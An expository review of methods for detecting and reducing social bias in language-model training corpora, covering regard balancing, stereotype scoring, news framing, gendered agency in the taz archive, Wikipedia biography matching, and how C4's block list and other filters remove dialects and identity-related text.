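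The words associated with negative regard for Black people include "breathe", "shot" and "misconduct", which probably come from reports of police killing Black people. Under Mixtral's instructions, being shot is not a reason for a negative label. Either the classifier mislabels harm done to someone as negative regard for them, or many of these reports also describe the victim as a suspect. An auditor would have to read the sentences to find out, and the answer matters a great deal if negative sentences are to be removed.

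### Capping negative regard

Udagawa and colleagues argue that a fair corpus should present groups with similar regard. Theirs did not, and "white" had the largest share of negative sentences among the race and ethnicity keywords, at over 20%. One likely reason is that English-language writers seldom mention that a person is white unless race is part of the story. To correct the imbalance, the team uses regard balancing, which randomly deletes negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about each group are negative.

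This changed the associations a lot. The probability of "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell to 19% of its earlier value, and that of "racists" to 18%. For Arabs, "terrorist" fell to 46% and "assaults" to 26%. "Terrorist" fell less because many sentences containing it were labeled neutral or positive and were kept. "Generosity" rose to 112% because the total used to calculate its probability had shrunk; no sentences about generous Arabs were added.

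A 1% cap on negative sentences is severe. If a corpus had 100,000 sentences about white people and 20,000 of them were negative, the program would keep 808 of the negative sentences and delete 19,192, or 96%. A 10% cap would delete 56% of them. Equal treatment of groups does not require the 1% cap, since every group could also have the same share of negative sentences at 10%.

The case for balancing is that some sentences do harm only when a corpus contains many like them. Udagawa and colleagues give the example of a sentence about people protesting against racist white police officers. A toxicity filter would rightly keep it, but a model trained on little else about white people may learn to associate them with racism.

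The team's own example, the report of a racist attack by three white men, shows the weakness. The cap would delete 96 in 100 such reports but keep "Not every white person is racist," even though the reports explain why anyone needs that reassurance. It would also keep reports that leave out the attackers' race, because the program never finds them. If the classifier does label Black victims of police violence negatively, the cap would also delete the reports of their deaths.

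There is also a practical problem, because the team worked with separate sentences and a corpus consists of documents. If a program deletes the sentence about the attack, the article may still say that police arrested "them" on Tuesday, and a reader cannot tell who was arrested. If it deletes the whole article, it also removes everything the article said about the victim.

A model may also need to see harmful text in training to recognise it. Görge and colleagues cite experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models in which filtering toxic text from the pretraining data made the models produce less of it but also weakened their ability to identify it. Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on the balanced corpus, so it is unknown whether regard balancing has a similar drawback.

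### Scoring how strong a stereotype is

The report of the attack is negative but is not a stereotype, because it attributes nothing to white people in general. "Asians are good at maths" is a stereotype with positive regard. A program that looks for explicit stereotypes therefore avoids some of the damage that regard balancing does, and finds flattering generalisations that a search for negative sentences would miss.

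Görge and colleagues built such a detector in two steps. First, Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, processes each sentence that contains a word from their group lists, along with the sentence before it. It identifies whether the sentence names a social group, what it says about that group, whether this is a belief or a factual statement, and whether it concerns behaviour or traits. It then classifies the sentence as a stereotype or not. The team wanted this step to flag too many sentences rather than too few.

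What the instructions count as a stereotype is debatable. One worked example says that women who stay in science fight harder than their male peers just to do their work, and the team marked it as a stereotype. The sentence does generalise about women, but it is also a claim about discrimination, and a corpus without such claims would give a model less information about how women are treated.

In the second step, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B describes the form of each flagged sentence, and a formula turns the description into a strength score from 0 to 1. The method comes from Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, who took their indicators from research on how people pass on stereotypes in conversation and writing. The main ones are:

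- **Generalisation of the group label.** "Women" covers a whole group, "these women" a part of it, and "Lotta" one person.
- **Connotation of the label.** A slur is negative, "women" is neutral, and "female heroes" is positive.
- **Grammatical form.** A noun such as "Asians" makes the group seem more like a single thing than an adjective does.
- **Generalisation of the content.** "She is aggressive" describes a lasting trait in abstract terms, while "she kicks him" describes one act.

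Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid weighted the indicators using existing rankings in which people had compared stereotypes four at a time. They fitted a linear regression that predicts a sentence's place in the ranking from its indicators. Generalisation of the label had the largest weight, followed by connotation and generalisation of the content.

The predictions missed the human scores by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. Görge and colleagues later noted that the human scores ran only from about 0.35 to 0.7, so an error of 0.07 is about a fifth of the range. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and retrained the formula on 142 sentences, which is still a small sample.

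The original formula measured how a sentence generalises but not how bad its content is. It gave 0.629 both to "Black people will steal anything" and to a sentence saying that Black people do not spend much time in nature. It also gave low scores to sentences about individuals, even when they implied something about the group. "Ben's mom said no because Jeremy is black" got 0.514, the same as a sentence praising a player called Jamal for an athletic move, though people had ranked the sentence about Jeremy far higher (0.626) than the one about Jamal (0.324). Görge and colleagues added an indicator for whether the described behaviour is negative, neutral or positive. That should separate the first two sentences, but it may not help with the one about Jeremy, where the only behaviour described is the mother's.

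### Constructed sentences and real text

The detector's first step was right on 93.4% of 237 sentences from StereoSet, which people wrote to test language models. On 134 real sentences from Small Heap, its accuracy was 68.7%, and adding the strength score raised it to 79.9%. Other detectors were also less accurate on Small Heap. ALBERT-V2, which was trained partly on StereoSet, dropped from 93.4% to 58.2%.

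Part of the drop comes from how the team chose the real sentences. Stereotypes are rare in ordinary text, so the team ran four models on 10,000 random sentences and drew similar numbers of sentences flagged by zero, one, two, three and four models. The sample therefore has far more borderline cases, and more stereotypes, than ordinary text. Stereotypes are still a minority, so accuracy is a poor guide to performance. The published averages imply that 30 of the 134 sentences were stereotypes, and the rest of the table follows from those averages.

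| Method | Sentences flagged | Real stereotypes among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 64 | 26 | 41% | 87% | 68.7% |
| First step and strength score | 33 | 18 | 55% | 60% | 79.9% |
| Flagging nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 77.6% |

A program that flagged nothing would be more accurate than the first step and almost as accurate as the full system. The strength score still helps by cutting false alarms from 38 to 15, but it also loses 8 of the 26 stereotypes that the first step found. These figures may slightly overstate the system's performance, because the team chose the cut-off that worked best on the same 134 sentences.

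With a slightly lower cut-off, the system flagged 36,681 of the 555,767 sentences about gender, age or religion in all of Small Heap and marked 15,645 for removal. If 55% of those were real stereotypes, as in the sample, removing them all would delete about 7,000 harmless sentences. One of the false alarms Görge and colleagues quote is a sentence stating only that a man is a Muslim Somali immigrant.

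Retraining a bias detector on one kind of text helps only with that kind of text. Bin Shiha (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in Higher Education Online Content*, fine-tuned a language model to find bias in humanities teaching materials. The model improved on those materials but transferred poorly to lectures in science and technology. A pretraining corpus mixes dozens of kinds of text, so an auditor who tests a detector on news cannot assume that it works on forums or recipes.

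### Why negated stereotypes cause errors

Görge and colleagues list negated stereotypes as one cause of false alarms, and the design of the scoring step suggests why. The model first extracts what the sentence says about the group, then answers the remaining questions from that extract alone. For "It is a myth that old people cannot learn to code", the label is "old people" and the extract is "cannot learn to code". The label is general, the trait is lasting and the content is negative, as in a sentence that endorses the stereotype. "It is a myth" is in neither part, so it does not affect the score.

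Reversing the score for negated sentences would not work, because a negation can also convey a stereotype. "The new Polish plumber was not drunk" praises the plumber, but only a writer who expected Polish plumbers to drink would mention it. The framework behind the indicators covers both this effect and irony. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid left both out because a model would have to interpret the sentence, and they wanted indicators that a model could identify as objectively as possible.

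Quotation raises a similar problem. When the team labelled the test sentences, they deliberately counted a quoted stereotype as a stereotype, because quoting one can still spread it. That is defensible for measuring what a model will be trained on, but it is a bad rule for deciding what to delete. If a historian quoted propaganda to explain it, deleting by this rule would remove the quotation and leave the explanation.

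### What a sentence implies

Some sentences imply a stereotype without stating it. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, use the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners take it to mean that women are less qualified, although the sentence attributes no trait to women. The IBM system would skip this sentence because it does not contain the word "female". The stereotype detector would process it but might well find no behaviour or trait to score.

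Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write out what 44,671 social media posts implied about groups of people. Three people judged whether each post was offensive, whether the writer meant to offend and whether it targeted a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote out the implied statement, for example that gay men are weak. They also judged whether the writer seemed to belong to the group, since the same words can be an insult from outsiders and a joke among members. The dataset contains about 34,000 pairs of a group and an implied statement. An auditor can use these pairs to see why a post is biased, which a "toxic" label doesn't explain.

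The models that Sap and colleagues trained on these answers were much better at flagging posts than at explaining them. The best one reached an F1 of about 79% for offensiveness and 70% for whether a post targets a group, but it could not reliably state what a post implied. It was based on GPT-2, a tiny model by present standards, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. The data is a more lasting limitation, because the posts came largely from joke forums, hate sites and collections of abusive tweets, and 82% of the annotators were white. Such posts are unlike a polite remark about hiring standards in a business magazine, whose readers may disagree about what the remark implies.

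A stereotype can also build up over several sentences. Giving the detector the preceding sentence helps when the later sentence names the group, but not when it refers to the group only as "they", because the word-list check has already screened that sentence out. A whole document can convey a stereotype without containing a single suspicious sentence. For example, a feature on two shopkeepers might describe one man's prices and the other man's faith, and only someone who read the whole piece would notice that it mentioned religion for just one of them.

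### Facts that sway the reader

The choice of facts can be biased even when every fact is true. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) calls this informational bias, meaning tangential, speculative or background information that a writer includes to sway the reader's opinion of someone. The paper contrasts it with lexical bias, which comes from word choice. "A Luton man was fined for dumping rubbish" becomes informationally biased if the reporter adds, without reason, that his parents came from Pakistan.

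For each of 100 news events, Fan and colleagues collected one article each from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators read each event's three articles together and marked 1,727 biased passages in total, of which 72% were informational. Even when the bias was lexical, two standard lists of opinionated words each found less than 1% of it. BERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on the articles, identified sentences containing informational bias with an F1 of only 43%.

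People found the task hard too. When two annotators worked separately, the passages they marked as informational overlapped with an F1 of only 0.34. They often disagreed on whether a detail was relevant background or an attempt to sway the reader, and they settled this by checking the other two articles. If another outlet had included the same detail, it was probably relevant. This check can't be done with only one sentence or one article.

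Later researchers had little data to follow this up with. According to *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024), only two datasets labelled biased sentences in the context of the whole article, and one of them had just 46 articles.

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison between outlets in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* They started with 1,907 sets of three articles on the same issue, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. For each set, they wrote a question that any of the three articles could answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered it from each article separately, and a program split the answers into single facts. A fact counted as shared if more than one outlet expressed it. For each remaining fact, another model used the matching paragraphs from all three outlets to estimate how many of five annotators would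 call the fact biased. Of about 71,400 facts, some 47,000 were shared, 19,200 appeared in one outlet but were neutral, and 5,200 were biased.

On 386 human-labelled facts, the system reached a macro F1 of 0.72 and a kappa of 0.45 against the annotators' combined judgement. The comparable figure for agreement between one annotator and the others was about 0.35. So the system agrees with the annotators about as well as another annotator would, though the annotators themselves often disagree.

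The method is better at finding slanted additions than omissions. If the left-leaning and centrist outlets report a fact and the right-leaning one leaves it out, the method counts the fact as shared and doesn't check whether the omission was biased. It also examines only the facts that appear in an answer, so it misses slanted details unrelated to the question.

Work aimed directly at omission is at an early stage. *What's in the News?* (2025) proposes matching paraphrases across articles to trace which information each one kept, dropped or took from a particular source, but this is an untested concept. *NewsLens* (2026) uses five cooperating language-model programs to identify what an article omits. Its evaluation covers 15 articles, too few to estimate an error rate.

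For a training corpus, the larger obstacle is finding other accounts to compare a text with. Major political news has parallel coverage, but a village newsletter, a product review or a family history usually does not. These systems also look for slant towards politicians and parties, and nobody has shown that they work as well for slant against, say, Roma or disabled people, who appear in fewer stories and seldom have an outlet on their side.

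Quotations make bias even harder to fix sentence by sentence. Nearly half of the informational bias that Fan and colleagues found was inside quotation marks, where a reporter can let somebody else express the opinion. The sentence may accurately record what a person said, and the bias lies in the reporter's choice to quote that person over others. Deleting the quotation would remove the slanted remark, but it would not add the views of people the reporter never asked.

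## Who acts, who speaks and who is named

A program can count who speaks, who acts, who is acted on and who is named across a whole article, whereas no single sentence shows whom the reporter chose not to quote. A word list is a poor tool for this because it treats "Anna Weber", "the minister" and "she" as three unrelated matches, even when they refer to the same person. The program has to track actors instead, where an actor is a person identified in the text, together with all the words that refer to that person.

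### Following a person through an article

Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play in the Newsroom*, built such a program for German news, extending one they had published for English in 2024. It works in five steps:

1. Software for recognising names finds the people in an article.
2. The program merges mentions that share part of a name, such as "Anna Weber" and "Weber".
3. A second piece of software links pronouns to the people they stand for.
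4. The program sorts people by their pronouns. The English version called someone a woman if more than 70% of her pronouns were feminine. The German version uses whichever pronoun is most common and drops anyone who has none.
5. It counts how often each person is a grammatical subject or object, speaks in direct or indirect quotation, and appears by name or by pronoun. It also scores the tone of the sentences that mention them.

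For each article, the program turns the counts into three ratios, once for women and once for men:

subject ratio = (subject roles + 1) / (object roles + 1)

quotation ratio = (direct quotations + 1) / (indirect quotations + 1)

naming ratio = (mentions by name + 1) / (mentions by pronoun + 1)

Adding 1 to every count, known as Laplace smoothing, avoids division by zero. An article gets a flag if the women's and men's ratios differ by more than 0.5, and a fourth flag if the average tone for the two groups differs by more than 0.3. The program removes articles with at least two flags. Users can change all these settings.

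An article can easily reach two flags, as this invented news item does: "Anna Weber dismissed Karl Lang on Monday. 'The figures were false,' she said. Lang said that he would appeal."

| Ratio | Weber | Lang | Difference | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | (2 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 3 | (2 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Quotation | (1 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 2 | (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
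| Naming | (1 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1 | (2 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1.5 | 0.5 | No |

The program would remove this item, which only reports a dismissal and quotes both sides. The item is so short that adding or removing one quotation changes the result. In long articles, the program can flag a very small difference. If men are subjects 40 times and objects twice, and women are subjects 38 times and objects twice, the ratios are 13.7 and 13. The program flags the article even though both groups are subjects about 95% of the time. Comparing those percentages, and only in articles where both groups have a reasonable number of roles, would avoid both errors.

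The team ran the program on the archive of *taz*, a left-leaning Berlin daily. In *taz2024full*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) describe collecting its 1.8 million freely available articles from 1980 to 2024, after no other German newspaper would give them its archive for free. One left-leaning paper can't represent the German press, but using a single source makes it easier to compare decades.

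### How well the program identifies people

The requirement for a pronoun excludes many people. Of the archive's 26,357 articles from 2023, the later of the team's two reports on that year covers only the 10,019 in which the program found a person with a linked pronoun. The program usually doesn't count people whom an article names only once, in a guest list or a caption, because no pronoun refers to them. If women are mentioned in passing more often than men, the program understates their presence and overstates how much attention each woman gets.

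German pronouns are also hard to link to the people they refer to, because "sie" can mean "she" or "they". *Fair Play in the Newsroom* illustrates unequal quotation with a profile of the politician Peter-Michael Diestel in which, it says, men speak directly while women appear only collectively, as in "Eppelmann, Heitmann und andere". Those surnames almost certainly belong to Rainer Eppelmann and Steffen Heitmann, two male politicians from East Germany. The error may have come from a program that read "sie" as "she" when it meant "they".

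Urchs and colleagues acknowledge that software for linking German pronouns is less accurate, and that they had no benchmark to test the program against. Their two reports on 2023 differ a good deal. The first counts 9,088 men and 8,073 women, and gives men 54.7% of all mentions. The second, published a few months later, counts 9,194 men and 6,892 women, and gives men 61.2%. The men's lead in mentions grew from 9 percentage points to 22, although the newspaper had not changed. The share of articles that use the generic masculine, a male form such as "Lehrer" for teachers of any gender, rose from 31% to 81%. The second paper does not explain these differences. Counting the people in a few hundred articles by hand would show which report is closer to the truth.

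### When no women appear

Suppose a football report has five male subjects, no male objects and no women. The men's subject ratio is (5 + 1) / (0 + 1), or 6, and the women's is (0 + 1) / (0 + 1), or 1. The difference of 5 exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the method flags the article for unequal agency even though it has no women to compare with the men. Smoothing gives the absent group a ratio of 1, as if women had been subjects and objects equally often. Even a single male subject would trigger the flag, because the men's ratio would be 2 and the women's would still be 1.

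The team's own example of unequal agency is of this kind. It is a report on the football club Eintracht Frankfurt in which a manager wins promotion on a small budget, a president runs the club and a player signs a new contract. All three are men. That the article leaves women out may deserve attention, but an auditor can find such articles just by counting the women in them.

The flaw affects nearly all the results on agency. None of the 17,796 articles that the team lists as removed to balance the corpus mentioned a woman, and 17,212 of them had one flag, usually for subject roles. Smoothing set the women's ratio to 1 in all of these articles, so the flags show only that men are usually subjects, as people in news stories generally are. The steady share of these flags over the decades therefore does not support Urchs and colleagues' conclusion that unequal grammatical agency is a persistent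 feature of the newspaper.

The team reports only 20 articles with several flags in the whole archive, which is also puzzling. The published formulas already give two flags to an article in which one man is the subject of two verbs and is quoted directly twice, and a daily newspaper must print many of those every week. Either the software applies a condition that the paper doesn't describe, or the count is wrong.

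### Presence and agency

Totals for a whole year avoid the problem of absent groups, because both women and men appear thousands of times. The second report on 2023 gives these counts:

| | Women | Men | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,892 | 9,194 | 57.2% |
| All mentions | 35,595 | 56,044 | 61.2% |
| Subject roles | 18,625 | 30,303 | 61.9% |
| Object roles | 1,119 | 1,540 | 57.9% |
| Direct quotations | 6,501 | 10,588 | 62.0% |
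| Indirect quotations | 2,529 | 4,215 | 62.5% |
| Mentions by name | 22,544 | 36,047 | 61.5% |
| Mentions by pronoun | 13,051 | 19,997 | 60.5% |

Men have 61.9% of the subject roles, mainly because they have 61.2% of the mentions. Mentions of men are subjects 54.1% of the time, compared with 52.3% for mentions of women. If women had been subjects at the men's rate, the gap of 11,678 subject roles would have shrunk only to about 11,060, so about 95% of this gap in agency comes from men being mentioned more often.

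Presence depends on how many people a text mentions and how often it mentions each one. The newspaper wrote about a third more men than women, and it mentioned each man 6.1 times on average and each woman 5.2 times. The second difference doesn't show up in a count of people, and a newspaper could write about as many women as men and still mention each woman less often.

In the 2023 figures, indirect quotations make up 28.0% of women's quotations and 28.5% of men's, which contradicts the paper's general account that men speak directly while writers more often paraphrase women. Women are quoted less often than men, both directly and indirectly. Writers use a name in 63% of mentions of women and 64% of mentions of men. Average tone is −0.01 for both groups on a scale from −1 to 1. In the earlier report on all 44 years, tone was consistently a little more negative for women, but a negative tone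 need not mean negative regard.

In 2023, this newspaper treated the women it wrote about much as it treated the men, at least on these measures, but it wrote about fewer women and at less length. Advice to quote women more directly would not address that gap in coverage.

### Removing articles to balance the newspaper

After flagging, the program balances the whole corpus by repeatedly removing the articles that contribute most to the imbalance, until the ratio of women to men is between 0.75 and 1.25 for both people and mentions. Urchs and colleagues report that the resulting corpus is near parity, that women appear in direct speech more often than before, and that the gap in subject roles shrank from about 30 percentage points to about 5.

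The team removed far too few articles for this. The count of people peaked in 2004, at 16,057 men and 7,523 women. The team removed about 400 to 500 articles in a typical year, and the removed articles contained 35,995 men in total, an average of two each. Removing 500 such articles from 2004 would leave roughly 15,050 men and raise the women's share from 31.9% to 33.3%, which is still two men for every woman.

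To reach the lower limit of 0.75, the program would have to remove 6,026 men, leaving 10,031. At two men per article, that means removing about 3,000 articles, six times the usual number. The program might have picked articles with unusually many men in 2004, but that would not bring the whole archive into the range. All the men it removed from more than four decades would be enough for only about six years like 2004, and the paper describes men as outnumbering women throughout the archive.

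The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It describes no reweighting, added articles or other large set of removals. The charts from before and after may count different sets of articles, or the list of removed articles may be incomplete. The reported removals don't account for the near parity, so anyone who wants to use the balanced corpus should recount it first.

The claim about direct speech fails because the balancing step removed only articles without women, so it cannot have added quotations from women or turned paraphrases into direct speech. It can raise women's share of all quotations, but only by removing some of the men's. An article that quotes three men at length and sums up a woman's view in half a sentence stays in the corpus unchanged.

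At 3,000 articles a year, removing enough articles to reach parity would also take out a lot of football coverage and much of the political coverage from the years when few women held office. Urchs and colleagues acknowledge that exclusion may remove valuable content and that their method cannot detect bias in the choice of topics. The remaining articles would mention women and men in more equal numbers, but a model trained on them would learn less about the institutions that kept women out.

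### From grammar to verbs

The grammatical subject of a sentence may have no control over what happens, as in "Maria was dismissed" or "Maria suffered a stroke". *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of how education researchers write about AI, explains that grammar can also hide the person responsible. "Policy requires disclosure" makes a document the actor and leaves out the administrators who wrote and approved it. A program that measures agency by counting how often people are subjects would wrongly credit Maria with agency and miss the administrators.

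One remedy is to look at what the verb implies. In *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) asked crowdworkers to judge the power and agency implied by about 2,000 verbs. The verbs appeared in bare sentences such as "X rescued Y", so that the characters' gender could not influence the answers. Power describes who has authority over whom. Someone who dominates another person has more power than that person, and someone who implores a court has less power than the court. Agency describes whether the person who acts seems decisive. "Determine" implies high agency, while "experience" and "wait" imply low agency.

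Agreement between annotators was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. The team points out that annotators seldom chose opposite labels. If the middle label counts as agreeing with either side, agreement on agency is 94%. But 78% of the verbs ended up with high agency, so annotators who picked labels at random in the same proportions as the final labels would reach about 83% on this measure.

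Sap and colleagues then compared male and female characters in 772 film scripts, controlling for how much text each character had. The flags in the *taz* study lack this control. An increase of one standard deviation in high-agency verbs in the narration went with odds about 61% lower that the character was a woman. Men also more often acted with power over someone else. Only 34.6% of the characters were female, but because of the control, this shortage does not explain the difference in agency.

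*Riveter* (Antoniak, Field and colleagues, 2023) turned the method into free software. It finds people, links pronouns to them, extracts who did what to whom, and looks up each verb in the list. In "Jack trapped Alice", Jack gains power and Alice loses it. Errors at any step carry over to the next. In *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction*, Neugarten (2025) checked the scores for one story by hand and agreed with 89% of the agency scores but only 57% of the power scores. For example, when a character "shakes his head", the software gives power to "he" for shaking something and takes it from "his head" for being shaken. The scores cancel out because it treats both as the same person. Neugarten chose a short story full of metaphor to test the software's limits, so plain news reports should give better results. However, pronoun linking gets worse in long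 texts.

A verb list also misses agency expressed by other words, as in "Her word was law in the laboratory". In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) trained a small language model to classify whole sentences as agentic (assertive or goal-directed) or communal (warm or helpful). It classified 91.7% of their test sentences correctly, compared with 46.7% for matching words against a list.

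That comparison probably makes the classifier look more accurate than it would be on real text. An OpenAI model produced the sentences by rewriting lines from biographies, once to sound agentic and once to sound communal, and two people removed the ambiguous results. Real biographies contain many sentences that are neither, such as "She was born in Leeds", but the classifier has to label each one as agentic or communal. Stereotype detectors were much less accurate on real text than on constructed sentences, and the same may be true of this classifier. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) already applies it to student essays about men and women, and defines the agency gap as the average share of agentic sentences in essays about men minus the share in essays about women.

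### Did the text or the event differ?

Even an accurate measure of agency leaves open whether the writer slanted the account or the people really had different amounts of power. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, faced this problem when they studied 2,542 battles in 20 language editions of Wikipedia. They translated the articles into English, used Riveter to score both sides, and subtracted the enemy's score from that of the side linked to the edition's language.

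Japanese, Hebrew and Russian articles gave their own side more power than the enemy, while Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles gave it less. Across the 20 editions, the gap in power had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the share of battles that the edition's side had won. The Japanese side won 61% of its battles and the Arabic side 31%. An honest account of a victory will contain more verbs like "capture" and "defeat" for the winner than for the loser, so the gap alone is not enough to conclude that some editors boast and others dwell on being victims.

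Xia and Gomez-Zara then controlled for whether each battle was a win, a loss or a draw, and for how editors had worked on the article. The differences between languages became easier to interpret but did not disappear. On a scale where each verb counts as +1, 0 or −1, the gap was still 0.34 points larger in Japanese articles than in English ones, and 0.40 points smaller in Vietnamese articles. A loss reduced the gap by 0.17 points. So language mattered beyond the result of the battle, though the control for result is crude because a narrow defeat and a rout both count as a loss.

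Gender raises the same difficulty. If most of the men a newspaper covers are ministers and most of the women are their constituents, its articles will show men making more decisions even if every reporter is fair. An auditor should compare women with men in similar positions before attributing the difference to biased writing.

Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, did this for 444,045 biographies of living people. For each article about a woman, they looked for the most similar article about a man, using the categories that Wikipedia's editors give each page. They might pair an American actress with an American actor, for example. Rare categories counted for more, since two people who are both "American short story writers" have more in common than two who are both "Living people".

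The program also has to avoid favouring articles with many categories, which share more of them with everybody. Dividing each article's category weights by the number of its categories goes too far the other way and favours short lists. Field and colleagues divide by a compromise:

(1 − s) × average number of categories + s × number of categories in this article

The setting s lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers tuned it on separate data. The average article has 9.3 categories, so with an illustrative s of 0.3, an article with 30 categories would have its weights divided by about 15.5 instead of 30. The program discards pairs that share fewer than two categories, because using a poor match is worse than having no match.

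Without matching, the words most typical of men's biographies included "season", "League" and "club", because Wikipedia covers more male than female athletes. With matching, words such as "himself" and "wife" replaced them. Matching also changed the comparison of article lengths, reversing it for Asian Americans.

| Biographies of | Average words, all articles | Words in the unmatched comparison group | Average words, matched articles | Words in their matches |
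|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 902 | 711 | 943 | 959 |
| Asian Americans | 738 | 711 | 792 | 854 |
| Hispanic Americans | 973 | 711 | 1,017 | 1,027 |

Compared with people of similar occupation and background, Asian Americans had shorter articles, while African and Hispanic Americans showed no statistically significant difference. Without this matching, all three groups appeared to have longer articles than other Americans. Women's articles were also shorter than those of their matches, at 669 words against 792. Earlier studies had found women's articles to be longer, but matching is only one of several differences between those studies and this one.

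Matching can reveal unequal treatment unrelated to occupation. The personal life section made up 7.3% of the average article about a transgender woman and 1.9% of the average matched article, often because editors wrote about the woman's gender there. There were only 134 such pairs, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

Finding a comparison group for race was harder, because editors seldom label anyone as white. Barack Obama's page has the category "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush's has "Governors of Texas", not "White Governors of Texas". Field and colleagues therefore compared minorities with Americans who had no racial label and estimated that about 90% of them were white.

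An auditor could match articles in the *taz* archive in a similar way. The data doesn't record an article's section, but it has a field for keywords, and dates are available. To test whether reporters treat women differently, comparing female and male ministers in the same year would work much better than comparing all women with all men.

Matching cannot show whether a newspaper's choice of subjects is skewed, and neither can a reference share fitted to the subject. If the newspaper profiles 90 male footballers and ten female ones in the same style, a comparison of ten matched pairs shows no difference and leaves out the other 80 men. An auditor therefore needs the unmatched counts as well.

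## Whose language is kept by filters

The builders of a corpus leave most decisions about what a model will learn from to filters, because nobody can read a billion web pages. According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), the filters usually remove low-quality text first, then duplicates, then toxic text. If a filter mistakes a group's way of writing for poor or offensive English, it removes the group's texts along with the spam, and the corpus becomes structurally biased even if nobody intended it.

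### How filters decide

A block list is a word list used to delete text. A language filter scores each document for how likely it is to be English and drops those below a threshold. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one such filter kept 28.2% of a pool of web text. Most of what it removed was presumably in other languages, but a strict threshold may also remove English with unusual grammar or spelling. A toxicity classifier works the same way, but scores how hateful or obscene a text seems.

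To build a quality classifier, developers collect texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, and train it to tell them apart from random web pages. The classifier then keeps the pages that look most like the good examples, so the choice of examples largely determines whose writing is kept. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a filter with Wikipedia as its standard mainly keeps Standard American English in the third person and a neutral, semi-formal register. OpenWebText, another common standard, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined one widely used quality filter and argued that it favours text by a narrow, powerful part of society.

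Many newer filters look for educational value instead, scoring pages from 0 to 5 with a small model distilled from a large one. Style still affects these scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. Average scores rose on all three filters they tested, from 1.19 to 1.49 on the most stable one. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages passed only after the rewrite. Some rewrites may have been clearer, and the test did not include dialects, but it does show that a page can fail because of how its author writes.

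These filters are also better at rejecting bad text than at recognising good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that the pages a quality classifier keeps do not closely resemble its good examples, and that classifiers learn irrelevant features such as length.

### The C4 block list

C4 is the best-documented case. Its builders started with the pages Common Crawl collected in April 2019. They dropped lines without final punctuation, documents with fewer than five sentences, and documents to which a classifier assigned a probability below 0.99 of being English. They also dropped every document containing an entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was created to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

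Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the block list. The list removed 8% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. A long text has more chances to contain a listed word, so the list is more likely to remove a court judgment or a medical handbook than an advertisement.

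Only 31% of a sample of removed documents fell into groups of mainly sexual text. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of 22 types of identity mention, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage.

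To see whose language the list removed, the team used a dialect classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets. It had learned which words are typical of tweets from places where the US census counted many Black, Hispanic or white residents. By its labels, the list removed 42% of documents in African American Language and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

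These rates are very unequal, but they explain little of why C4 contains so little AAL. Documents labelled AAL made up about 0.11% of the corpus before the block list and 0.07% after it. Most of the shortage arose earlier, from the other filters and from differences in who publishes web pages. Dodge and colleagues estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of C4's pages, and that Nigeria had 0.03% as many pages as the United States. The Nigerian figure is an undercount because many Nigerian sites use foreign servers, but it is still small for a country with tens of millions of English speakers. Even British English is a minority in C4, where Nayeem and Rafiei found the American spelling in 75% of cases.

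### Whose names the filters remove

A block list is only one kind of filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* compared seven filters on five samples of web pages from August 2024. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin the researchers could look up. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

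| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 block list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
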